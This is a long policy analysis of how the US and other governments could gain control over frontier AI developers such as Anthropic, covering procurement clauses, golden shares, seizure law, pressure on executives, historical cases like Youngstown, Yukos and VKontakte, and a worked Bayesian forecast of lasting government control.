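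The institute also notes that with about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But the Foundation for American Innovation supported the July FRONTIER Act, with its licensed private verifiers. Private verifiers that depend on developers for business have reason to be lenient, and government testers work for officials who may want leverage over developers. Publishing the test results, with dangerous details removed, would help expose both problems.

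Developers' own proposals deserve the same scrutiny. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic had a commercial interest in such a bill, but it also had a legitimate reason to want firmer limits on officials, because it had lost two models to an unexplained order four months earlier.

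### Contract terms for civilian agencies

A government can also gain lasting control through its standard contracts. In March 2026, soon after the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the General Services Administration published a draft clause for AI that civilian agencies buy. Suppliers would have to grant an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose, and their systems could not refuse work because of the suppliers' own policies. The draft also called for politically neutral answers, in line with a July 2025 presidential order against what it called "woke AI".

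The any-lawful-use term is level 1, but the ban on refusals could amount to an order to retrain the model, which is level 3. The level depends largely on whether an agency would accept a separate version of the model or expect changes to the one everybody uses.

In the draft's favour, it applied to all suppliers, and the agency asked for public comments before settling the wording. A developer could also decline to sell. But if the Pentagon and the civilian agencies all insist on the same term, a developer that declines loses the entire federal market over one disagreement. A supplier that already serves many agencies is in a weaker position than one still deciding whether to bid.

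### Registration and special shares in China

China already requires approval before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their models. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Purely internal use is exempt. By March 2025, officials had registered 346 services.

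The technical rules are more specific than anything in the American bills. A company must check at least 4,000 samples from its training data. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and must refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless questions. A company can run these tests itself before it applies.

The Chinese system is general and its standard is published, but it covers much more than safety. The prohibited content includes threats to state power and violations of "core socialist values" as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company also has little hope that an independent court will overturn a refusal. Clear numbers in a licensing law are therefore not enough to reassure American observers, because the government may have defined the hazard to include criticism of itself.

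Chinese state bodies also buy very small stakes in private internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance is now one of the country's leading AI developers. Outsiders often call such a stake a golden share, because it carries far greater rights than its size would suggest.

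### Votes, vetoes and dividends

The United States has also used a golden share. In June 2025 the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that the government received one. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing particular plants. When US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois that September, the administration objected and the company dropped the plan. The government's 10 per cent stake in Intel is worth billions of dollars more, but officials agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

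The size of a stake is thus a poor measure of control. The rights that come with it are much better.

| Kind of holding | Money for the state | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Dividends and any rise in value | No votes |
| A 5 per cent voting stake | Dividends and any rise in value | Little, unless other owners are divided |
| A golden share | Little or none | A veto over listed decisions |
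| A majority of the votes | Most of the profit, usually | Chooses the board |

A veto over product releases would be level 2 even if the government owned only one share. A majority of votes would be level 4. A non-voting stake would formally be level 0, but it would still give officials a financial interest in the company they regulate. They might hesitate to stop one of its models, or they might treat a rival more harshly.

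Talk of federal stakes in AI developers has grown since June 2026. Trump has spoken publicly about the idea, and OpenAI reportedly proposed a stake of 5 per cent. A stake of that size in Anthropic would be worth about $87.5 billion, based on the company's value after its first day of trading in November, which the Associated Press put at about $1.75 trillion. Even if the shares carried ordinary votes, they would give the government little influence over Anthropic, because the founders hold most of the control through special shares. The government would have more influence if it also had rights to appoint directors, veto releases or buy more shares later at a fixed price.

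How the state gets the shares matters too. If a developer offers them publicly and its competitors can refuse to do the same without penalty, the deal looks like a partnership, though perhaps one meant to win favour. If the developer offers them while waiting for permission to release a model, the reasoning in the Nollans' case applies, because shares do nothing to make a model safer.

A company has the least bargaining power when it is in financial trouble. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the failing insurer AIG $85 billion and demanded almost 80 per cent of its shares. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no legal power to take the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeal court later threw out the ruling because it found that the shareholder that sued had no right to bring the claim. Frontier developers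 have promised to spend huge sums on computing power, so one of them could someday need a similar rescue.

A government can apply this kind of pressure without owning shares. The US government forced out General Motors' chief executive in March 2009, when it was only a lender to the company. It became the majority owner that July, said it would stay out of daily management, and sold its last shares in 2013.

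### What a seizure would meet in court

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman said a stoppage would endanger American troops. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, much as AT&T's executives had in 1918.

The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that he could seize the mills only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gave him that power, and neither did. In 1947 Congress had considered allowing seizures in labour disputes and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Truman returned the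 mills, and the workers went on strike.

A president who sent officials to run Anthropic today would face the same problem Truman did in *Youngstown*, the lack of a statute authorizing the seizure. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Congress could still authorize a seizure, and it can act quickly. In 1918 it authorized Wilson to take control of the telephone system less than three weeks after a member introduced the bill. The strongest warning of a seizure would therefore be a bill authorizing one, especially if the president supported it.

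The Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay. "Just compensation" normally means the market value at the time of the taking, and $1.75 trillion is about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Hashim and colleagues put Anthropic's value at its share offering lower, at $1.3 trillion. The government would also have to pay for temporary control. In 1951 the Supreme Court made it cover some of the losses a coal company suffered while officials controlled its mine during the Second World War.

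Officials might hope to lower a company's price before seizing it. A 1961 Supreme Court case partly addresses Porcaro's question about seizing Anthropic "at a discount". The court said it would be unjust for a public authority to reduce a property's value by threatening to take it and then pay the reduced price. That helps an owner who can connect the fall in price to the planned seizure. The connection would be harder to prove if officials had blacklisted the company a year earlier and given a different reason.

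Control without seizure costs a government far less, because courts seldom order compensation when a regulation only makes a business less profitable. A government can usually refuse a licence or restrict a model's uses without paying the owner. The compensation rule protects developers well from level 4 and gives officials a financial reason to stop at a lower level.

### The argument over public ownership

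Supporters of public ownership want different things from it. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a public stake as part of a wider campaign to stop the gains from AI going mainly to a few rich owners. In October 2025 his Senate committee staff published an estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. If that happened, workers would lose wages while shareholders collected the savings, and a public stake would return some of the money. The estimate is very uncertain, but the argument depends only on a large shift of income from workers to owners. Either non-voting shares or a tax would serve this purpose.

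Schneier's plan would bring OpenAI and Anthropic under public control by turning them into public agencies. He thinks a company that answers to investors will build its models to serve them, whereas an agency would answer to voters. The plan applies if the markets reject the companies. This condition is practical because the government would pay much less for a failing company, and the public might otherwise have to rescue its owners and get nothing in return. In November, however, investors backed Anthropic rather than rejecting it.

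Opponents reply that a government would be a bad owner of a business that changes so fast. They argue that competition would suffer, as Cheng and Katzke warned, and that researchers could leave. Skilled staff left several oil companies after they were nationalized, though not Aramco. An agency would also have to ask Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year, and a budget dispute could stop a training run halfway.

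Others object to the concentration of power. A private developer can refuse to help with mass surveillance, and courts can protect it for refusing, as Judge Lin did. A president could fire the head of a government agency on the same day they refused an order. Schneier's supporters can answer that nobody elected Amodei either, and that Congress can write limits into an agency's founding law. This reply is fair as long as Congress keeps enforcing those limits after the agency becomes indispensable.

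A government can also build a public model without taking over a company. In September 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose weights and training methods anyone can inspect. It was well behind the leading commercial models, so it could not replace them for the hardest work. But it gave the public an alternative without requiring the Swiss government to take a share in any company or a veto over its releases.

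## Judging pressure on executives and staff

A government can also pressure a developer's executives and staff, which often takes less legal power than acting against the company's contracts, models or shares. A chief executive who fears losing their job, visa or liberty may concede something that the company could have fought in court. The executive avoids a personal loss, while the shareholders bear most of the cost of the concession.

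### Why people are a point of control

Much of a developer's capability depends on what its researchers know, so a state may try to gain access to it by threatening, detaining, vetting or recruiting them. Recruitment is the gentlest method. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. They volunteered, and the army wanted their advice, so this is very weak evidence of an attempt at control.

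jhallard expects vetting and visas to be stronger levers. Officials could require security clearances for some AI work, exempt favoured companies, and renew visas faster for those companies' staff. But pressure can destroy the skills it is meant to capture. In jhallard's invented scenario, three or four important people leave within a month and the research teams have to reorganize around the gaps. The others stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves.

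The United States lost a leading rocket engineer, Qian Xuesen, in a similar way. Qian had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 officials withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist ties, then stopped him from leaving the country. They let him go to China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme. His knowledge was still useful after five years, but knowledge of how to train a frontier model goes out of date much faster, so even a one-year travel ban could keep most of its value from a rival.

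### Six forms of pressure

| Form | Where it becomes visible | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Public denunciation | Speeches, posts and hearings | Attacking a famous person wins votes |
| Demand for removal | Posts and letters to the board | Real misconduct or a conflict of interest |
| Loss of a clearance or visa | Lawsuits and unexplained staff changes | Ordinary vetting or a backlog |
| Travel ban | Missed conferences and press reports | Protection of secrets, or a pending inquiry |
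| Investigation | Subpoenas, searches and company filings | Evidence of a crime |
| Arrest | Court records, where courts are open | Evidence strong enough for a charge |

More severe pressure is not always better evidence that a government is seeking control. Where courts are independent, prosecutors need evidence to charge someone, so a real crime may be the most likely explanation for an arrest. Joseph Nacchio's conviction, for example, did not show whether the NSA had punished Qwest. The three-year investigation of Phil Zimmermann ended without a charge.

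A clearance case from April 2025 was easier to interpret. President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the federal cybersecurity agency and had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump accused Krebs of abusing his office. The order also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he then worked, although they had no part in his government work. Krebs resigned a week later. SentinelOne said the order affected fewer than ten employees, but a similar order could have done far more damage to a company that relied on classified work.

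In October 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, on charges of fraud and tax evasion. Fourteen months later it auctioned the company's main production unit to recover taxes, and the state oil company Rosneft ended up with it. Even after the arrest and takeover, judges disagreed about Russia's motive. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2011 that Russia had treated Yukos unfairly, but did not find that it had misused the tax case to destroy the company. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded in 2014 that bankrupting Yukos had been the main aim.

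### Intel in August 2025

Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, fifteen days before the government obtained a tenth of the company.

- **6 August.** News broke that Senator Tom Cotton had written to Intel's chairman about Tan's ties to China. As Reuters' *Trump demands 'highly conflicted' Intel CEO resign over China ties* (2025) recounts, Tan had invested at least $200 million in Chinese technology firms, some of them linked to the military.
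- **7 August.** Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED" and had to resign immediately. He gave no evidence.
- **11 August.** Tan met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House. Trump then called Tan's rise "an amazing story", according to Axios' *Intel CEO appears to win over Trump* (2025).
- **15 August.** The press was already reporting plans for a federal stake.
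- **22 August.** Intel's board approved the deal. The government received 9.9 per cent of the company in return for releasing $8.9 billion that Intel had already won.

Trump connected the demand with the stake. He said he had asked Tan for 10 per cent at their meeting and added, "He walked in wanting to keep his job" (GBH, 2025). This is strong evidence that he used the threat to get the stake, but he likes to present himself as a dealmaker and may have exaggerated.

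The idea of a stake seems to have come first. Reuters' *Intel CEO sought help from Nadella and Huang before meeting Trump* cites two unnamed sources saying Lutnick had been discussing an equity stake for weeks. Lutnick also wanted taxpayers to get something for their money, a reason unrelated to Tan. The government had already bought $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, as Fortune (2025) noted.

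Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit show how officials closed the deal with Intel. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's notes of a call from David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to its finance chief. Shapiro warned him against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary given to the directors, Shapiro acknowledged that they could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The directors recorded that the proposed terms were not attractive, but approved the deal two days later.

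The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. On 10 December, a judge will hear the company's motion to dismiss the case. Paisner also alleges that Intel's law firm had a conflict of interest. The D&O Diary (2026) explains that the firm had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work, allegedly to avoid an executive order against it. If so, the government had influence over the board's advisers as well as Intel's chief executive.

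The demand for Tan's resignation therefore probably didn't create the plan for a stake, but it made the plan much easier to carry out. It brought Tan to Washington within four days and gave him a personal reason to please the president. Its largest effect may have been on the price. MP Materials received new money for its shares, whereas Intel gave up shares for money it had already been awarded. According to Intel, the deal also had commercial benefits, because the government dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to earlier grants.

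Trump stopped asking for Tan's removal once talks on the stake began. Nothing about Tan's Chinese investments had publicly changed in those few days. If they had made him unfit to run Intel, a federal stake would not have changed that.

### Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 Trump intervened to have Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Huang had resigned after admitting an affair with a Chinese businesswoman suspected of spying, though the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her. Nvidia's board first rejected his offer to return. On 22 November Trump publicly called for his reinstatement, and the next day the board voted for it unanimously. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that senior government officials had taken part in an assessment before the vote.

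*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." The directors had other reasons to change their minds. Many employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang's return, and the shares opened 33 per cent higher after the news. But if Trump's wishes decided the vote, the government chose who would run the company, which is at least level 3 on the scale of control.

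Huang now owes his job partly to a president whose administration licenses Nvidia's exports and is investigating whether a customer diverted Nvidia chips to China. Gratitude could make Huang as compliant as fear would. An observer who looks only for attacks on executives would miss this kind of influence.

### Travel limits in China and the Manus case

Chinese officials reportedly limit travel by AI specialists, but most of the evidence comes from unnamed newspaper sources. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, though they had not banned such trips outright. Officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the United States would detain them as bargaining chips. The officials had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei.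 Canada arrested her at American request in 2018, and she could not go home for almost three years.

Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its users. Its founders started in China and moved the business to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year, Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Officials advised AI specialists against US travel, 2025 | Unnamed sources |
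| Some staff of DeepSeek, a leading developer, had to hand in their passports, 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| The commerce ministry reviewed the sale of Manus, January 2026 | Public statement |
| Officials barred two Manus founders from leaving China, March 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| The state planning agency prohibited the sale, April 2026 | Public decision |

The reported ban on the founders' travel is plausible because its timing fits between two official acts. It could also be routine, since investigators in many countries stop people from leaving during an inquiry. Whatever officials intended, the ban would have given them leverage over a company that had moved its headquarters beyond their reach. China's prohibition of the sale is level 2 because it determined who could acquire the technology. The founders' travel was the only part of the dispute that an outsider might have noticed between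 January and April, for example if the founders had missed a public event abroad.

The general travel advice is weaker evidence of an attempt to control any one developer, because it covered a whole profession and concerned a real security risk. It would be stronger evidence if officials lifted it for one company's staff after that company accepted an unrelated demand.

### How Pavel Durov lost VKontakte

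Pavel Durov co-founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in 2006. During protests over a disputed election in December 2011, the Federal Security Service (FSB) told him to close opposition groups on the site. He refused publicly, and armed police came to his door.

Durov's allies then came under pressure too. In April 2013 investigators searched the company's offices over a claim that Durov had driven into a traffic policeman. That month his two co-founders sold their combined 48 per cent stake to United Capital Partners, a Russian investment fund. In December the FSB demanded the personal data of the organizers of groups supporting the protests in Ukraine, and Durov refused again. In January 2014 he sold his 12 per cent stake to a business partner of Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin. He announced his resignation on 1 April and withdrew it two days later,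 but the company enforced it on 21 April. He left Russia, and by September Usmanov's internet group owned the whole company.

Durov also had a commercial dispute with United Capital Partners, which accused him of using VKontakte's resources to build Telegram, his new messaging service. An investor in any country might want to remove a founder for that reason. But the fund's complaint doesn't explain the FSB's demands, which came both before and after the fund bought its shares. Most likely, political pressure weakened Durov's position and made his fellow shareholders willing to sell, and rival owners took advantage.

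In 2014, the Russian state helped replace an owner of VKontakte who had refused its requests with owners who had more reason to accept them. The state did not take ownership itself, so the immediate result fell short of level 4. Companies linked to the state gas producer Gazprom took control of VKontakte in 2021.

Durov was vulnerable because he owned only 12 per cent of VKontakte and depended on other shareholders. Anthropic's founders hold special shares that protect them much better from a hostile buyer, but a government that cannot outvote the founders has more reason to put pressure on them personally. Durov did not publish the FSB's demand for Ukrainian data until April 2014, four months after he received it and days before he lost his job, but outsiders could see the searches and the share sales much earlier.

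### Attacks on Dario Amodei and pressure on staff

Officials attacked Amodei by name during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. On 26 February 2026 Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei, called him a liar with a "God-complex" in an online post. The next day Hegseth accused Amodei and his company of "duplicity" and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Trump called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs".

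These attacks were relatively mild. Neither Hegseth nor Trump asked Anthropic to replace Amodei, and he kept his job. But Michael and Hegseth had power over the company's contracts, and both wanted Anthropic to accept the any-lawful-use term before a deadline. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the personal language as evidence of the government's motive. She also recorded that Michael later relied on Amodei's leaked message to staff, although nothing showed that officials knew of it when they made their formal finding. Employees elsewhere could reasonably conclude that candid internal messages might be used against their company.

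Thirty-eight people who work in AI argued in a brief to Lin that the penalties would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. They wrote in support of Anthropic, and their brief cannot show how many researchers actually kept quiet. But their fear had a specific basis, because a company had just suffered for its public statements.

There is much less evidence about clearances and visas. None of the three measures Lin reviewed withdrew Anthropic's clearance for classified work. The June 2026 export order kept many of Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models for two weeks, but the order's text concerned the models, not the employees' right to work. Neither fact rules out quieter pressure. An engineer whose visa renewal stalls rarely learns why, and a company has good reason not to complain in public while the application is pending.

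Officials can use visa fee exemptions to favour one developer's staff over another's. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The rule covered all employers, but it let the homeland security secretary exempt an entire company in the national interest. The fee itself is ordinary immigration policy, but it would be a warning sign if the secretary exempted every leading developer except one in a dispute with the government.

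### Noise or a campaign

Politicians often insult technology executives, and most insults lead to nothing. Attacks are more serious when officials with legal power over the company repeat them. A senator who denounces a chief executive every week can hold hearings, but a commerce secretary can refuse an export licence. Attacks are also more serious when several officials make the same charge within days, which suggests a shared plan, though they may only be copying the president.

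The other feature is a demand that the company can satisfy. Trump's first post about Tan asked only for his resignation, and the demand for shares became public about a week later. An observer should therefore note what officials ask for after the first attack. If they ask for something that would address the executive's alleged misconduct, such as the sale of an investment that creates a conflict, the attack may be sincere. If they instead ask for shares, a contract term or control over a release, and stop criticizing the executive once they get it, they were probably using the executive to pressure the company.

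## Turning several signs into one probability

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the US government had included an ultimatum, a blacklisting, court rulings for both sides, and an export ban that was imposed and lifted within three weeks. People who combine such evidence by feel tend to give too much weight to the latest event. Combining it arithmetically shows where two observers disagree and lets them check later whose estimate was closer, though the inputs remain just as uncertain.

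American intelligence agencies worked on the same problem during the Cold War. *A Study in Indications Methodology*, by Ramsey and Boerner, described a first experiment in measuring how strongly different patterns of signs pointed to different kinds of attack. It distinguished tactical warning from strategic warning. Tactical warning comes from detection devices after an attack has begun and leaves a few hours at most. Strategic warning comes earlier and rests on estimates of the enemy's intentions and actions. Customers of an AI developer need strategic warning, because Fable 5's users had no time to prepare once the June order took effect.

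### A question that can be settled

A usable forecasting question specifies the developer, the power, how long the power must last and the deadline. Without these details, as in "Will the government take over Anthropic?", people will disagree about the answer even after the event. This section's example is a question that someone could have started forecasting on 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum: will the US government hold binding power over Anthropic's permitted uses or releases for 90 consecutive days before March 2027?

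"Binding" means an order or formal condition that Anthropic cannot lawfully ignore. A contract term that the company freely accepts does not count. Exclusion from government contracts does not count either, because it leaves Anthropic in charge of its own rules. If exclusion counted, the supply-chain-risk designation that took effect in March would have settled the question by early June.

Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can reverse its answer. Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026), a set of play-money prediction markets, included one on whether the government would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Manifold settled that market as a yes after Hegseth's post of 27 February, then reopened it because a post was not legal paperwork. A Polymarket question on whether the designation would end excluded temporary court blocks, so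 Judge Lin's order in March could not settle it. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted its controls on the evening of 30 June, and customers regained access to the model on 1 July. A question on whether the controls would end in June would therefore have settled as a yes, but one on whether access would return in June would have settled as a no.

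The 90-day condition matters most. Without it, the export-control directive of 12 June would have settled the question that afternoon, and an 18-day suspension would have counted the same as years of control. Manifold's question *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* has this weakness because it sets no minimum duration and counts a forced shutdown of the company as taking control.

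The drawback of a duration condition is that a government can gain a lot in 18 days. Anthropic made promises about early access and jailbreak reports before it got its models back, and those promises don't count under the question unless they become binding. A hospital that relies on Claude also needs a different question, since even a week without the model could harm the hospital.

### The starting probability

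The starting probability should reflect everything known before the first new sign. The record of oil takeovers suggested a 1 to 3 per cent chance per year of state ownership. A government needs less money and less law to gain binding power over uses or releases than to take ownership, so binding power should be more likely. But the question covers only one company and requires 90 days, which makes it less likely.

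Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), a forecasting page with 82 participants, stood at 20 per cent in November 2025, before the dispute became public. The forecast covers the period up to the end of 2028, so if the risk is the same every year, it implies about 7 per cent a year for all American AI companies together. A figure of 5 per cent for Anthropic alone is therefore reasonable and perhaps a little high, though 1 or 10 per cent would also be defensible.

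Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January, which demanded any-lawful-use terms from every AI supplier, was public by then. The 5 per cent estimate should already reflect it, so counting it as a new sign would count it twice.

Wider conditions can justify a higher starting probability for every developer. The Cairo Review lists four: a model that crosses a recognized threshold of danger, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a foreign breakthrough. Military dependence was already partly present in February 2026, because Claude was in use on classified systems.

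### How one sign changes the odds

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in this form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

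Counting cases shows why the rule works. Suppose that 5 of 100 disputes like Anthropic's will end in lasting control, and that governments issue a public ultimatum in 60 per cent of those 5 and 20 per cent of the other 95. The likelihood ratio of an ultimatum is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Of the 22 disputes with an ultimatum, 3 will end in control and 19 will not, so an observer who sees an ultimatum should put the chance of control at 3 in 22, or about 14 per cent. The rule gives the same answer, since the starting odds of 0.053 multiplied by 3 are 0.158, and 0.158 divided by 1.158 is 0.136.

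The example also shows why false alarms are so common. An ultimatum is a fairly good warning sign here, but 19 of the 22 ultimatums are false alarms because most disputes never lead to lasting control.

To choose a multiplier, an observer has to estimate how often the sign would appear even if the conflict were not escalating, a step people usually skip. Angry words from officials should get a multiplier close to 1, which hardly changes the probability, while a binding measure that reaches beyond the original dispute should get a much higher one.

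### Signs that depend on each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the signs already counted. For two signs the rule is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A.

Hegseth's ultimatum and the designation that followed are a clear example. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported on 24 February that officials had threatened both to make the designation and to invoke the Defense Production Act. Once Anthropic refused, a designation was fairly likely whether officials wanted lasting control or only to carry out their threat.

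Suppose that a designation with no earlier warning signs would have a 40 per cent chance of appearing if control was coming and a 10 per cent chance if not, a ratio of 4. After an ultimatum and a refusal, those chances might be 80 and 40 per cent, so the ratio falls to 2. It can fall further if the designation is already expected. Traders on Manifold put the chance of a designation at 97 per cent while the paperwork was still pending, so the formal notice added almost no information.

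Another way to handle dependence is to list the possible causes, make a separate forecast for each, and combine the forecasts, weighting each by how likely its cause is. In June, FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, did this for the ban on Fable 5 (*How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended*, 2026).

| Possible cause of the ban | Chance that this was the cause | Chance of a negotiated compromise if so |
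|---|---|---|
| Political leverage | 52% | 49% |
| Worry about foreign access | 30% | 54% |
| Sincere mistake | 10% | 45% |
| Dangerous capability | 8% | 49% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a probability of about 50 per cent for a compromise. This estimate hardly depends on the cause, which is useful when people disagree about officials' motives.

But agreement between such forecasts can mislead. FutureSearch also predicted under all four causes that Americans would get Fable 5 back first and foreign customers months later, and it treated the agreement as a useful check. In fact, everyone got it back on the same day. One forecasting system had made all four predictions from the same reading of the order, so their agreement added little evidence.

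### The forecast, step by step

The multipliers below are illustrative judgements. Nobody has measured them, and there are too few past disputes of this kind to do so.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Multiplier | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Starting point | | 0.053 | 5% |
| 24 February | Ultimatum | 3 | 0.158 | 14% |
| 27 February to 4 March | Designation | 2 | 0.316 | 24% |
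| 26 March | Judge Lin's injunction | 0.5 | 0.158 | 14% |
| 12 June | Export-control directive | 3 | 0.474 | 32% |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | 0.4 | 0.189 | 16% |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit's ruling | 1.5 | 0.284 | 22% |

The June directive gets a full 3 because it was largely a new event. A different department issued it under a different law, for a reason that had little to do with military contracts. It was not completely independent, though, because it came from the same administration. Someone who suspected a coordinated campaign would choose a lower number.

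The September ruling gets only 1.5 because the exclusion from contracts it upheld does not count as control under the question's wording, though the ruling did strengthen the government's position in any later bargaining. Judge Lin's final ruling in August is not in the table because it mostly confirmed what her March order had led people to expect.

### Calming signs

An observer who raises the estimate after every threat but never lowers it after calming signs will greatly overestimate the probability. Leaving out the injunction and the end of the export controls, for example, raises the result of the same calculation from 22 to 59 per cent. Calming signs are easy to miss because a withdrawn order usually gets less attention than a new one.

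Legal acts deserve more weight than words here too. On 19 June, President Trump told an interviewer that he no longer saw Anthropic as a danger to national security, though it might have been one a week earlier. FutureSearch then moved its central estimate for Fable 5's return to Americans from around 12 July to 7 July, and revised it to 9 July when no order followed. Lutnick's letter of 30 June was much stronger evidence, because it changed the law that applied to the company. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that a licence was "no longer required".

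Even so, the multiplier for that letter is 0.4. A multiplier of 0.2 would have been reasonable if officials had simply admitted a mistake, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Together, the directive and its removal multiply the odds by 1.2. The June episode left the government slightly more likely to gain lasting control than before, since it had used a new power and no court had ruled against it.

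### Which inputs matter most

Doubling any one multiplier has the same effect on the result as doubling any other, so the inputs that matter most are those on which reasonable people could disagree most.

| Change to the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Start at 1% | 5% |
| Start at 10% | 38% |
| Count the designation as independent, at 4 | 36% |
| Give the June directive 1.5 instead of 3 | 12% |
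| Give the September ruling 1 instead of 1.5 | 16% |

The starting probability affects the result most, but the treatment of the designation also matters. Two observers who agree about every event of 2026 can still end at 5 and 38 per cent because they started with different probabilities in February. Arguing about the September ruling will not resolve that disagreement. They should compare their starting figures and the past cases each had in mind.

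An observer who starts at 10 per cent and also treats the designation as independent gets 55 per cent. The calculation therefore supports a statement such as "more likely not, but far from negligible", but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a 22 per cent chance from a 25 per cent one.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

False alarms can make people dismiss later warnings. Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Defense Department, used the heading "Timing and the Cry-Wolf Syndrome" for this problem in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Israel had the same problem in 1973. It prepared for war in the spring, but no attack came. In October, its military intelligence judged war unlikely until almost the last moment before Egypt and Syria attacked.

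The Cipher Brief also points out that a policymaker who acts on a false alarm visibly loses political capital and damages relationships, while one who waits can blame the uncertainty. This makes waiting attractive even when the evidence is good.

Waiting for certainty is also dangerous. Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that military planners who count on an unambiguous warning may never get one. *Strategic Warning*, an article published by the CIA, adds that people often fail to predict the timing of an attack even when they could have judged its probability much earlier. It therefore puts more weight on early collection and analysis than on last-minute reports. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos in late April, six weeks before Lutnick's order to Anthropic. That gave people outside the government reason to think a restriction more likely, though they could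 not have predicted the hour of the order.

How high the probability must be before someone acts depends on the costs of the two mistakes. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this trade-off as the central problem of warning, along with the time needed to respond. In the simplest case, preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, so preparing is worthwhile when

probability > C ÷ L.

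Two organisations can accept the same forecast and still be right to act differently, because they stand to lose different amounts. Suppose a hospital group would lose $20 million if its AI model became unavailable for three months, and could avoid the loss by spending $2 million on a second supplier. It should spend the money once the chance of the loss passes 10 per cent. A competitor that would lose only $4 million should wait to spend the same $2 million until the chance passes 50 per cent.

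A low threshold produces many false alarms, so the hospital group should expect to waste its $2 million more often than not. A high threshold risks ignoring true warnings, as customers of the encryption company Crypto AG did when they dismissed rumours about it while the CIA secretly owned it for decades.

### Where the signs appear, and how late

| Place | What it can show | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
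| The product itself | A model withdrawn or changed in one country | None |
| Court dockets | Orders, sworn statements and officials' emails | Days for a complaint, weeks or months for the evidence |
| Contract notices | New terms, awards and cancellations | Up to 90 days for many defence awards |
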